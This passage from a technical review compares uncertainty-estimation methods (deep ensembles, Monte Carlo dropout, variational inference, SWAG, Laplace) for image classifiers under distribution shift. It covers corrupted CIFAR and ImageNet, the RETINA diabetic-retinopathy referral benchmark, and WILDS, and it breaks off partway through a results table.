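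### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using only clean images. They then applied 16 kinds of artificial corruption to each test set at five levels of severity, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each. They compared seven methods: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and two variants that reduced computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. On CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, they tuned every method's settings for the best likelihood on held-out images.

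Each method therefore has 80 scores per dataset, and lower scores are better. The table's lower-quartile and upper-quartile columns correspond loosely to light and heavy corruption.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, lower quartile | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, upper quartile | ImageNet ECE, lower quartile | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
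| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.747 | 0.057 | 0.164 | 0.914 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.670 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.899 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.633 | 0.017 | 0.109 | 0.922 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.572 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.835 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.029 | 0.187 | 0.604 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.728 | 0.034 | 0.123 | 0.896 |
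| Last-layer variational | 0.058 | 0.275 | 0.732 | 0.065 | 0.148 | 0.938 |

Dropout had a slightly lower calibration error than the ensemble on both datasets under light corruption, but the ensemble's error was clearly lower under heavy corruption. The ensemble also had the best Brier score at every quartile and the highest accuracy on shifted images. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped a little.

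The ensemble's lead over the ordinary network grew with shift in absolute terms, but not as a share of the ordinary network's score. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's Brier score was 0.078 better at the lower quartile and 0.175 better at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, the difference grew from 0.050 to 0.079. As a share of the ordinary network's score, the improvement fell from 32% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 9% on ImageNet. The absolute lead grew because the ordinary network had more error for the ensemble to reduce. This fits the finding of Abe and colleagues, described earlier, that ensembles do only as well on shifted images as their results on the original test set would predict.

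Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did better only because it had more weights. They doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy corruption. However, Abe and colleagues found a wider network that matched an ensemble of four, so the 2019 result applies only to the widening that Ovadia and colleagues tried.

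### Temperature scaling fitted on clean images

Temperature scaling worked well on lightly corrupted images but lost most of its advantage under heavy corruption. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.022 at the lower quartile to 0.180 at the upper quartile. The user fits the temperature once, on clean images, so it stays the same when accuracy falls. Suppose that after scaling, a network's accuracy and average confidence on clean images are both 0.92. If heavy blur lowers the accuracy to 0.50 but the average confidence only to 0.70, the calibration error is at least 0.20.

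Temperature scaling still helped in these image tests, since the ordinary network's upper quartile was 0.288. In another of Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, models predicted whether people would click on an advertisement, and shift was simulated by replacing a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score there than no correction.

### Variational inference and the middle of the ranking

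Mean-field variational inference did best under shift on MNIST's handwritten digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on the unshifted test set. To make it work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block of the network random, removed batch normalisation and tuned the starting values carefully. Its Brier score under heavy corruption was then second only to the ensemble's. They report no result for the full method on ImageNet, where they found it difficult to get working. On the advertising data, it performed so badly that they left it out of the main charts.

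This verdict applies to the variational methods of 2019. Shen and colleagues later trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with IVON and improved on ordinary training in both accuracy and calibration. The MNIST result has held up better. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods ranked differently on MNIST than on the other datasets, so a small, easy benchmark was a poor guide even to other standard benchmarks.

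The methods between the ordinary network and the ensemble are harder to rank. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. Their ImageNet figures support this for calibration error but not for the Brier score, on which dropout was worse than the ordinary network at all three quartiles. Dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better, but its predictions separated likely from unlikely classes less well. Ovadia and colleagues also describe the last-layer methods as worse than the ordinary network on shifted data, but last-layer dropout was slightly better on ImageNet by both measures.

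The study also included less standard data. On the advertising data, ensembles had the best Brier score under most levels of shift, but dropout did better once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. Another experiment used DNA sequences from ten known types of bacteria, mixed at test time with sequences from 60 unknown types. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

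### MultiSWAG on corrupted CIFAR-10

Ovadia and colleagues tested neither SWAG nor the Laplace approximation. Wilson and Izmailov repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the study in 2020 to compare deep ensembles with MultiSWAG, which draws several networks from a Gaussian around each ensemble member. They used a similar 20-layer network and again applied 16 corruptions at five levels of severity, but left out artificial frost because they had trouble producing it.

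MultiSWAG also had an advantage on images with noise, weather effects and digital distortions, similar to the one described earlier for blurred images. With ten runs each, MultiSWAG had a lower negative log-likelihood and calibration error than the deep ensemble, mainly at higher levels of corruption.

The comparison matches training time but not prediction time, because MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks and the ensemble averaged ten. The extra networks probably do not explain all of MultiSWAG's advantage. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, ensembles gained little from members beyond the fifth, so adding 190 ordinary networks to the ensemble would probably have helped less than MultiSWAG's samples around each solution did.

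Wilson and Izmailov also trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 after shuffling 20% of the training labels. With ordinary training, test error fell, rose, and then fell again as the networks became wider, a pattern called double descent. A single SWAG run reduced the rise, and combining ten runs removed it, so wider networks were always better. This is relevant to datasets with many wrong labels, where an unlucky choice of width could otherwise make a network worse.

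In the same year, Ashukha and colleagues compared single-run methods by their deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independently trained networks whose averaged predictions would match a method's test performance. Many sophisticated methods matched only a few networks, even when they averaged far more predictions. This supports placing single-run methods between an ordinary network and a large ensemble, at least on clean CIFAR and ImageNet images.

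### What Uncertainty Baselines standardised

Results from different papers are hard to combine because the networks, training schedules and amount of tuning differ. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Baselines*, note that when researchers re-examine a group of papers, they often find that a simpler method works best, and that the original experiments did not show this because they were flawed or had too little tuning. *Uncertainty Baselines* therefore provides a library of tested code that fixes the base network, training set and measures for each task, so that a researcher can change only the uncertainty method.

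Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* describes its library as the successor to Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark and two others. At its release, the library had 83 implementations, covering 19 methods and nine tasks. The base network for CIFAR is usually a Wide ResNet-28-10, which is much larger than the ResNet-20 used in the earlier studies. For ImageNet, it is mainly a ResNet-50. The measures include accuracy, calibration error, selective prediction, prediction time and results on shifted images, and the reported figures cover several random seeds.

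Nado and colleagues did not aim to rank the methods. They left the legend off their ImageNet chart of eight methods to discourage readers from picking a winner, and they refer readers to an online leaderboard for the scores. The CIFAR and ImageNet collections included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and several kinds of variational inference, but not the Laplace approximation or SWAG, two of the main single-network methods. The most carefully standardised comparison therefore does not show how those two perform relative to the others.

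### Newer architectures

The studies so far all used ResNets, which are convolutional networks, meaning they pass small filters across an image. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, examined whether ordinary networks in 2021 were still as overconfident as those Guo and colleagues had studied in 2017. They collected measurements from 180 image classifiers in 16 families and tested no Bayesian methods.

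Two families of models that don't use convolutions, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and best calibrated on ImageNet. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them with an architecture designed for text. MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. Both remained better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling, and their calibration error grew more slowly as the corruption in ImageNet-C became more severe.

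The advantage also held on images without artificial corruption. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected in the same way as the original, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of the classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The families that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet generally did so on these sets too.

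Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean images is usually weak evidence of good calibration under shift. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods, including temperature scaling, on one architecture, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared architectures, whose calibration comes from training. Temperature scaling directly corrects calibration on clean images. A user can thus place more trust in a network that was well calibrated without correction than in one that needed a large correction.

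They could not explain the differences in calibration between model families by size or pretraining alone. Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. Increasing one ResNet's pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images did not change its calibration error after temperature scaling, which stayed at 0.0185. They suspect that the absence of convolutions matters, but did not test its effect separately.

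They also compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one in selective prediction, where a network can decline to predict, with a small penalty for each declined case and a larger one for each error. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every decline rate up to 70%. An uncertainty method that improves calibration at the expense of accuracy may therefore leave the user worse off.

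### Large pretrained models

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined in *Plex* whether uncertainty methods still help large pretrained models. Their image model is a vision transformer pretrained on up to four billion web images. They added BatchEnsemble to its later layers and replaced the last layer with one that models how noisy each image's label is likely to be. They evaluated this model and a companion language model on 40 datasets.

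Even the ordinary pretrained networks were well calibrated on clean images, with an average calibration error below 2.5% across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The additions roughly halved this error. BatchEnsemble combined with the modified last layer ranked best on average over 139 measures on image tasks. BatchEnsemble did better here than in Zamyatin and colleagues' test with a small network, which does not rule out their suggestion that the method needs scale.

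Network size often mattered more than the uncertainty method. Tran and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested how well they could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The scores below are AUROCs.

| Model | AUROC, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Plex, small | 0.864 |
| Plex, medium | 0.906 |
| Plex, large | 0.954 |
| Ordinary network, large | 0.929 |
| Deep ensemble, large, fine-tuned from one pretrained network | 0.940 |
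| Deep ensemble, large, each member pretrained separately | 0.946 |

Moving from the small to the large version of Plex raised Tran and colleagues' overall score by 0.090, while replacing one large network with a full ensemble raised it by 0.017. Each step up in size took about four times the computation, as much as an ensemble of four smaller models, and the larger single model tended to score higher than that ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues had seen no such benefit from doubling their networks, but those were small and not pretrained.

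The last two rows also matter to anyone who builds an ensemble from a downloaded model. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network several times takes far less compute than pretraining several networks, but it gave a weaker ensemble on ImageNet too, presumably because members that start from the same weights differ less.

These models classified more than 99% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so no ensemble could raise accuracy by more than one percentage point. Results were weaker on datasets unlike the pretraining photographs, such as satellite pictures and images of tissue from colorectal cancer. Pretraining did not help on retinal scans, where ResNet-50s trained from scratch with existing uncertainty methods were more accurate.

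### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat deep ensembles as the standard for other methods to match. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* compares methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. It calls deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty, at five times the compute of a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg write in their survey that Monte Carlo dropout underestimates uncertainty on images unlike the training data.

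Zamyatin and colleagues' 2026 test on CIFAR-10, described earlier, gives the clearest recent evidence for part of the ranking because every method used the same architecture. The ensemble had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error, while Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated than a single network but no more accurate. Paplhám and colleagues found that the ranking on CIFAR-10 depends on which decision the uncertainty estimates are used for.

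The positions of Laplace, SWAG and dropout relative to one another remain unsettled, partly because papers run them in different forms:

| Paper | Dropout | Laplace | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) | Rate 0.05 | Last layer, KFAC | SWAG with correlations, collected over 40 extra epochs |
| *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* | 25 passes | Includes last-layer version | SWAG without correlations |
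| *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) | Rate 0.2, 20 passes | Last layer with KFAC on CIFAR-10, diagonal on ImageNet | Ensemble of three |

These choices can change how a method ranks. In the one-weight model used earlier, dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.2 would give standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.80 on the same data. The *Evidential Transformation Network* experiments used a diagonal Laplace approximation on ImageNet because of limited computing resources, and Daxberger and colleagues had found the diagonal form the weakest of three. An ensemble of three is also easier to beat than one of five or ten. In the *Tubular Riemannian* experiments, last-layer Laplace did much worse on CIFAR-100 than the paper's own method. Tuning the prior by marginal likelihood made the Gaussian very wide, which made the probit formula inaccurate. Sampling the logits instead only partly closed the gap.

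Other work changes ordinary training, often without comparing the results with Bayesian methods. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a calibration error of 9.19% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Focal loss, which gives less weight to training examples the network already classifies confidently, reduced this to 1.77%, while accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.9%. They also found that calibration was best early in training and then deteriorated while accuracy improved only slightly. Their image experiments did not include a deep ensemble, Laplace or SWAG, so they do not show whether an ensemble would further improve a network trained this way. Even so, an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy loss is a weak baseline by current standards, and beating it on calibration is less convincing evidence for a method than it was in 2019.

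### Three claims to check on real data

Someone who knew only these benchmarks could reasonably expect the following on a new image task:

1. **Ensembling helps.** Averaging at least five independently trained networks gives higher accuracy, a lower negative log-likelihood and a lower Brier score than one network of the same architecture, on both in-domain and shifted images. The claim does not extend to a larger network with the same total computation, or to calibration error, on which dropout and temperature scaling sometimes beat ensembles under light corruption.
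2. **The ensemble's lead grows with shift.** The difference in Brier score between one network and the ensemble is larger on shifted images than on in-domain ones. The benchmarks support this for the absolute difference only. A real test would contradict it if the difference stayed the same or shrank when the images came from a new hospital, camera or region.
3. **Single-network approximations fall in between.** Monte Carlo dropout, last-layer Laplace and SWAG have a better negative log-likelihood and Brier score than an ordinary network, and worse ones than an ensemble of five. This is the weakest of the three claims, since dropout already fell below the ordinary network on corrupted ImageNet images, and one SWAG run came close to an ensemble of five on CIFAR-100 in Maddox and colleagues' tests.

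## Retinal screening: a test with referral to doctors

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes and one of the leading causes of blindness in working-age adults. Early detection can prevent loss of vision, but grading every patient's retinal photographs by hand takes more time than screening services have. A network could handle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a doctor, an approach called selective prediction. Since 2017, researchers have used this task to compare approximate Bayesian methods. The RETINA benchmark also tests networks on photographs from another country, so researchers can use it to check claims drawn from CIFAR and ImageNet.

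### Early referral tests

Leibig, Allken and colleagues introduced the referral test in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017). They used retinal photographs from a competition on the website Kaggle. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage). They used Monte Carlo dropout to detect grade 2 or worse, and referred the images on which the predictions varied most.

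They mainly measured how well the predicted probability of disease separated diseased eyes from healthy ones, using the AUC (another name for AUROC), in percent. The AUC was 92.7 on all the test images and rose to 95.6 when they referred the most uncertain 30%. On Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 images, it rose from 95.5 to 97.8.

The referrals also made some clinical sense. At one uncertainty threshold, patients with one eye labelled healthy and the other diseased accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images but only about 8% of the rest, even though the network judged each eye separately. Uncertainty was less useful for recognising images that were not retinas. Many Kaggle retinas were hard to classify, so their uncertainty overlapped with that of ImageNet photographs.

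Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) turned the test into a benchmark in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. For each method, they trained a small network of about 2.5 million weights nine times on the Kaggle images, which came from the United States. They also tested it on APTOS, a collection from India with different patients and cameras. The table gives the AUC before and after referring half the images.

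| Method | US, all images | US, half referred | India, all images | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 82.5 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 82.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.1 | 87.8 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 81.8 | 87.2 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| Mean-field variational | 82.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
| Single network | 82.0 | 84.9 | 73.8 | 76.3 |

Referral helped every method in both countries, and the methods ranked in almost the same order in each country after referral. That order differed from published results on the UCI datasets, small tables of numbers that researchers often used to test Bayesian methods. On those datasets, mean-field variational inference had ranked well above dropout. Filos and colleagues suspected that years of tuning on such simple data had favoured methods that do not work as well elsewhere.

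### How RETINA works

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021) extended this work with RETINA, presented in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. The training set has 35,126 US images from EyePACS, the source of the Kaggle data, and the US test set has 42,670. About 20% of the training images are positive, meaning grade 2 or worse, the level at which international guidelines advise referring patients to an eye specialist. Some labels are wrong, and many images have visual artefacts.

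Every method uses a ResNet-50, which has roughly ten times as many weights as the earlier network. Band and colleagues compared a MAP network with Monte Carlo dropout and four kinds of variational inference: mean-field, rank-1, function-space and radial. Radial inference is a mean-field method that samples its weights differently to make the gradients less noisy. They also built an ensemble of each, making twelve methods in all.

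For each method, the researchers tried at least 32 settings, chose the one with the best AUC on held-out US images, and used it to train six networks with different random seeds. Each ensemble combined three of these networks, and the reported ensemble score is the average over six such ensembles. Because the ensembles share members, the reported standard errors probably understate how much the scores would vary with new training runs.

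To simulate referral, they ranked the test images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, removed the most uncertain share and scored the predictions for the rest. With two classes, every method therefore refers the images whose averaged probability is closest to 0.5. Disagreement among networks affects referral only by changing that average.

### More severe disease than in training

In one task, Band and colleagues trained the networks without images of grades 3 and 4, then tested them on 3,524 images of those grades. All these images are positive, so accuracy here is the share of diseased eyes the network detects. The table gives accuracy in percent, from an extended version of the paper (2022).

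| Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 74.5 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| MAP network | 74.4 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
| Mean-field variational | 71.5 | 86.7 | 94.1 |
| Radial variational | 52.0 | 59.3 | 63.9 |

Referral raised accuracy for all twelve methods. Dropout reached 100% accuracy when it referred about half the images, while the MAP network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. The deep ensemble detected no more disease than a single network.

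This shift is fairly mild, because many signs of severe retinopathy are stronger versions of the signs of moderate retinopathy. Most of the networks that detected the severe cases well were also confident about them. When Band and colleagues used entropy to tell the severe images from the familiar ones, dropout had an AUROC of 34.9, below chance, so it was generally more certain about the severe images than about the familiar ones. The radial ensemble had the highest AUROC, 79.7, but detected only 54.4% of the diseased eyes. As in the comparisons by Paplhám and colleagues, a method can be good at detecting unfamiliar images and poor at selective prediction.

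### Patients and cameras from another country

In the other task, models are trained on US images of all grades and tested on 2,929 APTOS images from India. The patients and cameras differ, and the Indian images are noisier. The table gives the AUC with no images referred and with 70% referred. The ranks are based on the AUC with 70% referred, and $d$ is the difference between the ranks.

| Method | US, all | India, all | US, 70% referred | India, 70% referred | US rank | India rank | $d^2$ |
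|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout ensemble | 92.5 | 94.1 | 97.7 | 62.3 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 94.0 | 97.4 | 65.3 | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.3 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 74.1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 67.4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| MAP network | 87.4 | 92.2 | 94.9 | 55.4 | 5 | 12 | 49 |
| Function-space variational | 88.5 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 77.2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
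| Radial ensemble | 84.9 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 60.9 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.5 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| Radial variational | 83.2 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 66.4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Rank-1 variational | 85.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 75.1 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 85.4 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 94.2 | 11 | 1 | 100 |
| Mean-field variational | 83.3 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 12 | 2 | 100 |

Without referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the US ones. Nearly all of them also met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening, which is to detect 85% of diseased eyes and clear 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout methods met it on the US images. Judging by these figures alone, the networks appear to have transferred well.

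On the Indian images, referral lowered the MAP network's AUC from 92.2 to 55.4, little better than chance. Dropout's AUC fell to 65.3 and the deep ensemble's to 67.4. Mean-field variational inference, which had the lowest US score with 70% referred, kept an AUC of 93.0. Most methods were also more certain about the Indian images than about the US ones, so their uncertainty did not generally indicate the shift.

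The different mix of grades does not explain the failure. About 41% of the APTOS images are positive, twice the US share. When Band and colleagues resampled APTOS to match the US mix, the AUC without referral rose further, but results at high referral rates remained much worse than on the US images. They suspect that differences in equipment or patients caused the failure.

### How far the rankings carried over

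The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For $n$ methods without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The last column of the table sums to 468, so with 70% referred the correlation is $1 - 2808/1716 = -0.64$. A hospital that chose its method by the US results would have tended to choose one that did badly in India. Without referral, the same calculation gives about 0.84, so the networks ranked similarly as plain classifiers in both countries.

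The correlation of −0.64 is less certain than it looks, because six of the twelve methods are ensembles of networks from the other six, which leaves only six independent approaches. The correlation is −0.77 for the single models and −0.60 for the ensembles, but six methods are too few to rule out a true correlation of zero in either group. Without the two mean-field methods, the correlation for the remaining ten is −0.38.

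A single pair of datasets can show that a ranking may not carry over, but not how often this happens. It also cannot show why, because the patients, cameras, image quality and possibly the graders' habits all changed together.

### Why AUC and accuracy disagree

With 70% referred, the rankings by accuracy have a correlation of 0.23 instead of −0.64. Accuracy on the Indian images also varied much less between methods (85.4% to 94.0%) than AUC did (55.4 to 94.2).

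The AUC of the remaining images depends heavily on which ones the network keeps. Suppose a network keeps 85 healthy and 15 diseased images and gives them all a probability of disease near zero. Its accuracy is 85%, but its AUC is about 50 because the probabilities don't separate the two groups. Another network keeps 45 healthy and 55 diseased images, classifies 40 of the diseased ones correctly, and gives the other 15 the same low probabilities as the healthy ones. Its accuracy is also 85%, but its AUC is 86. The MAP network's results in India, 85.4% accuracy and an AUC of 55.4, would fit the first pattern, in which the network confidently classifies nearly every diseased image it keeps as healthy.

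The radial methods raise the correlation because they had the lowest accuracy in the US and were near the bottom in India. Without them, the correlation for accuracy is −0.25. Their accuracy on all the US images was 74.2%, lower than the 81% from calling every eye healthy, which suggests a badly placed decision threshold.

Band and colleagues conclude that most methods failed in India and that referring images by their uncertainty was no better than referring at random. This is true when performance is measured by AUC, but referring half the images raised accuracy for all twelve methods. The deep ensemble's accuracy, for example, rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. With 70% referred, only the MAP network was less accurate than without referral. It misclassified 14.6% of the images it kept, compared with 13.8% of all images, so choosing referrals at random would have worked about as well. A clinic should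 look at both measures, since accuracy can be acceptable even when most of the remaining errors are missed disease.

### The benchmark claims on retinal images

RETINA only partly tests the three claims from CIFAR and ImageNet. Its ensembles have three members instead of five, it reports negative log-likelihood but not the Brier score, and it omits SWAG and the Laplace approximation.

| Method | NLL, US | NLL, India | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India |
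|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 1.27 | 2.68 | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 1.07 | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| Dropout ensemble of 3 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 91.6% | 87.6% |

The deep ensemble beat the MAP network on both NLL and accuracy in both countries, so the claim that ensembling helps holds here. The claim that its lead grows with shift holds for NLL, where the lead grew from 0.67 to 1.08, but not for accuracy, where it shrank from 1.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

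On NLL, one dropout network did much better than an ensemble of three ordinary networks, even in the US, although dropout was expected to fall between a single network and an ensemble. The ordinary networks were extremely overconfident. Giving every US patient the same 19% probability of disease would have scored about 0.49, better than the deep ensemble. Temperature scaling would probably have removed much of this gap, but with two classes it could not have changed which images the MAP network referred.

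Every method also had a worse NLL in India, even though its AUC was higher there, so checking AUC alone would have missed the problem.

### Tuning on images from the new country

The extended version repeats the comparison with different tuning. Band and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, averaged over all referral rates, on a mixture of US and Indian validation images, rather than the highest AUC on US images. They had 733 labelled Indian images and repeated these images so that the two countries counted equally. The networks still trained only on US images. The table gives the AUC on the Indian test set, averaged over all referral rates.

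| Method | Tuned on US images | Tuned on both |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field ensemble | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Mean-field variational | 88.7 | 84.3 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| Function-space variational | 83.7 | 90.5 |
| Function-space ensemble | 83.2 | 93.8 |
| Rank-1 variational | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| Dropout ensemble | 79.4 | 86.9 |
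| Radial variational | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| Radial ensemble | 76.2 | 95.3 |
| MAP network | 74.7 | 76.0 |

The radial ensemble rose from eleventh place to first, and mean-field variational inference fell from second to ninth. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is zero, although both use the same methods and test images. Much of the apparent difference between methods on the Indian images therefore depends on how the researchers chose the settings. Band and colleagues argue that papers should always state whether tuning used shifted data.

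Some of the gains in India came with worse results in the US. The radial ensemble's average AUC on US images fell from 89.5 to 80.6, but the dropout ensemble's fell only from 95.4 to 95.2. The new settings did not improve the deep ensemble's results in India.

The results also depended on how the images were prepared. Before training, Band and colleagues subtracted from each pixel the average colour around it, computed with a Gaussian window. With 70% of images referred, widening this window from 10 to 15 pixels raised the deep ensemble's AUC on the Indian images from 67.4 to 82.2. On the US images, AUC fell slightly, from 95.0 to 93.8, so anyone tuning on those images alone would not have chosen the wider window.

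### Later tests in other hospitals

Tran and colleagues later extended the benchmark's code to large pretrained networks. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) evaluates function-space inference on the same transfer from US to Indian images.

The most informative follow-up is by Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*. They tested a MAP network and nine approximate Bayesian methods on the US and Indian collections, the French Messidor-2 collection, and images from routine care in a Finnish hospital district. The table shows the AUC of networks trained on US images, before and after referring half the test images.

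| Method | US | Finland | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 95.0 → 97.4 | 93.9 → 96.4 | 95.9 → 99.1 | 95.5 → 88.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.7 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 97.3 | 96.9 → 99.7 | 95.2 → 86.2 |
| Mean-field variational | 94.8 → 97.6 | 93.4 → 96.8 | 96.7 → 99.4 | 95.6 → 85.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.8 → 97.9 | 94.4 → 98.0 | 96.8 → 99.6 | 95.3 → 88.9 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 95.4 → 98.1 | 93.1 → 97.1 | 97.4 → 99.9 | 96.1 → 86.9 |

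Referral lowered the AUC in India for all ten methods, although these networks were better classifiers than those in RETINA, so one team's weak networks do not explain the failure on APTOS. But referral raised the AUC for every method in Finland and France, so a change of country does not by itself make uncertainty estimates useless.

Jaskari and colleagues did not find the advantage that mean-field variational inference had shown in India. After referral, the mean-field ensemble had the lowest AUC in India of the five ensembles tested, and the single mean-field network did worse than the MAP network. Jaskari and colleagues attribute their MAP network's good uncertainty estimates to strong regularisation. Band and colleagues had used an unusual mean-field method, in which the prior's mean always equalled the approximate posterior's, so the KL term limited only the widths of the Gaussians.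 Jaskari and colleagues estimated error by resampling the test images, not by repeating the training, so small differences between their methods mean little.

The results also depended on the direction of transfer. When Jaskari and colleagues trained on Finnish images and tested on US ones, referring half the images to doctors lowered the deep ensemble's AUC from 89.1 to 86.5 but raised dropout's from 88.2 to 90.4.

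They also trained networks to predict all five grades, and scored them with a measure that penalises a prediction more the further it is from the correct grade. Under this measure, referral by entropy no longer helped on the Finnish images, because entropy ignores the distance between grades. Ranking the images by expected penalty instead made referral useful again.

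## Tests on wildlife, satellite, laboratory and hospital data

The retinal tests all concern one disease and one kind of photograph. WILDS, a broader benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, contains ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real use, for example when photographs come from a new camera site. Seligmann and colleagues compared approximate Bayesian methods on six of them. More recent studies add hospital images, satellite pictures under simulated cloud, and engineering measurements.

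### What shifts in the six WILDS datasets

| Dataset | Task | What changes in the test data | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the species in a camera-trap photograph (182 classes) | Camera locations | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | Identify the building or land use in a satellite image (62 classes) | Years | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment given to cells under a microscope (1,139 classes) | Laboratory batches | Accuracy |
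| PovertyMap | Predict the wealth of an area in Africa from a satellite image | Countries | Correlation with true wealth, in urban or rural areas, whichever is worse |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Weight given to comments that mention particular demographic groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating from its text | Reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

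For each species, F1 combines the share of its photographs that the network finds with the share of the network's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

Except on PovertyMap, every network started from pretrained weights. For the image tasks, Seligmann and colleagues gave each network a new last layer with random starting weights and then trained the whole network. On these five datasets, they applied variational inference and the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, but applied dropout and SWAG to the whole network. They averaged ten samples for each Bayesian prediction. Most ensembles had five members, but those on CivilComments had four.

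The researchers chose settings using validation data, which included shifted data where WILDS provides it. The results therefore apply to users who have a few labelled examples from outside the training source. As in RETINA, the ensembles shared members, so the reported error ranges are probably too narrow.

### Camera-trap, satellite and cell images

The table gives results on the shifted test images. Higher is better for F1 and accuracy, and lower is better for expected calibration error (ECE). The FMoW columns show results for the worst region.

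| Method | iWildCam F1 | iWildCam ECE | FMoW accuracy | FMoW ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | RxRx1 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.280 | 0.140 | 31.0% | 0.526 | 8.3% | 0.262 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.274 | 0.138 | 30.7% | 0.520 | 8.3% | 0.288 |
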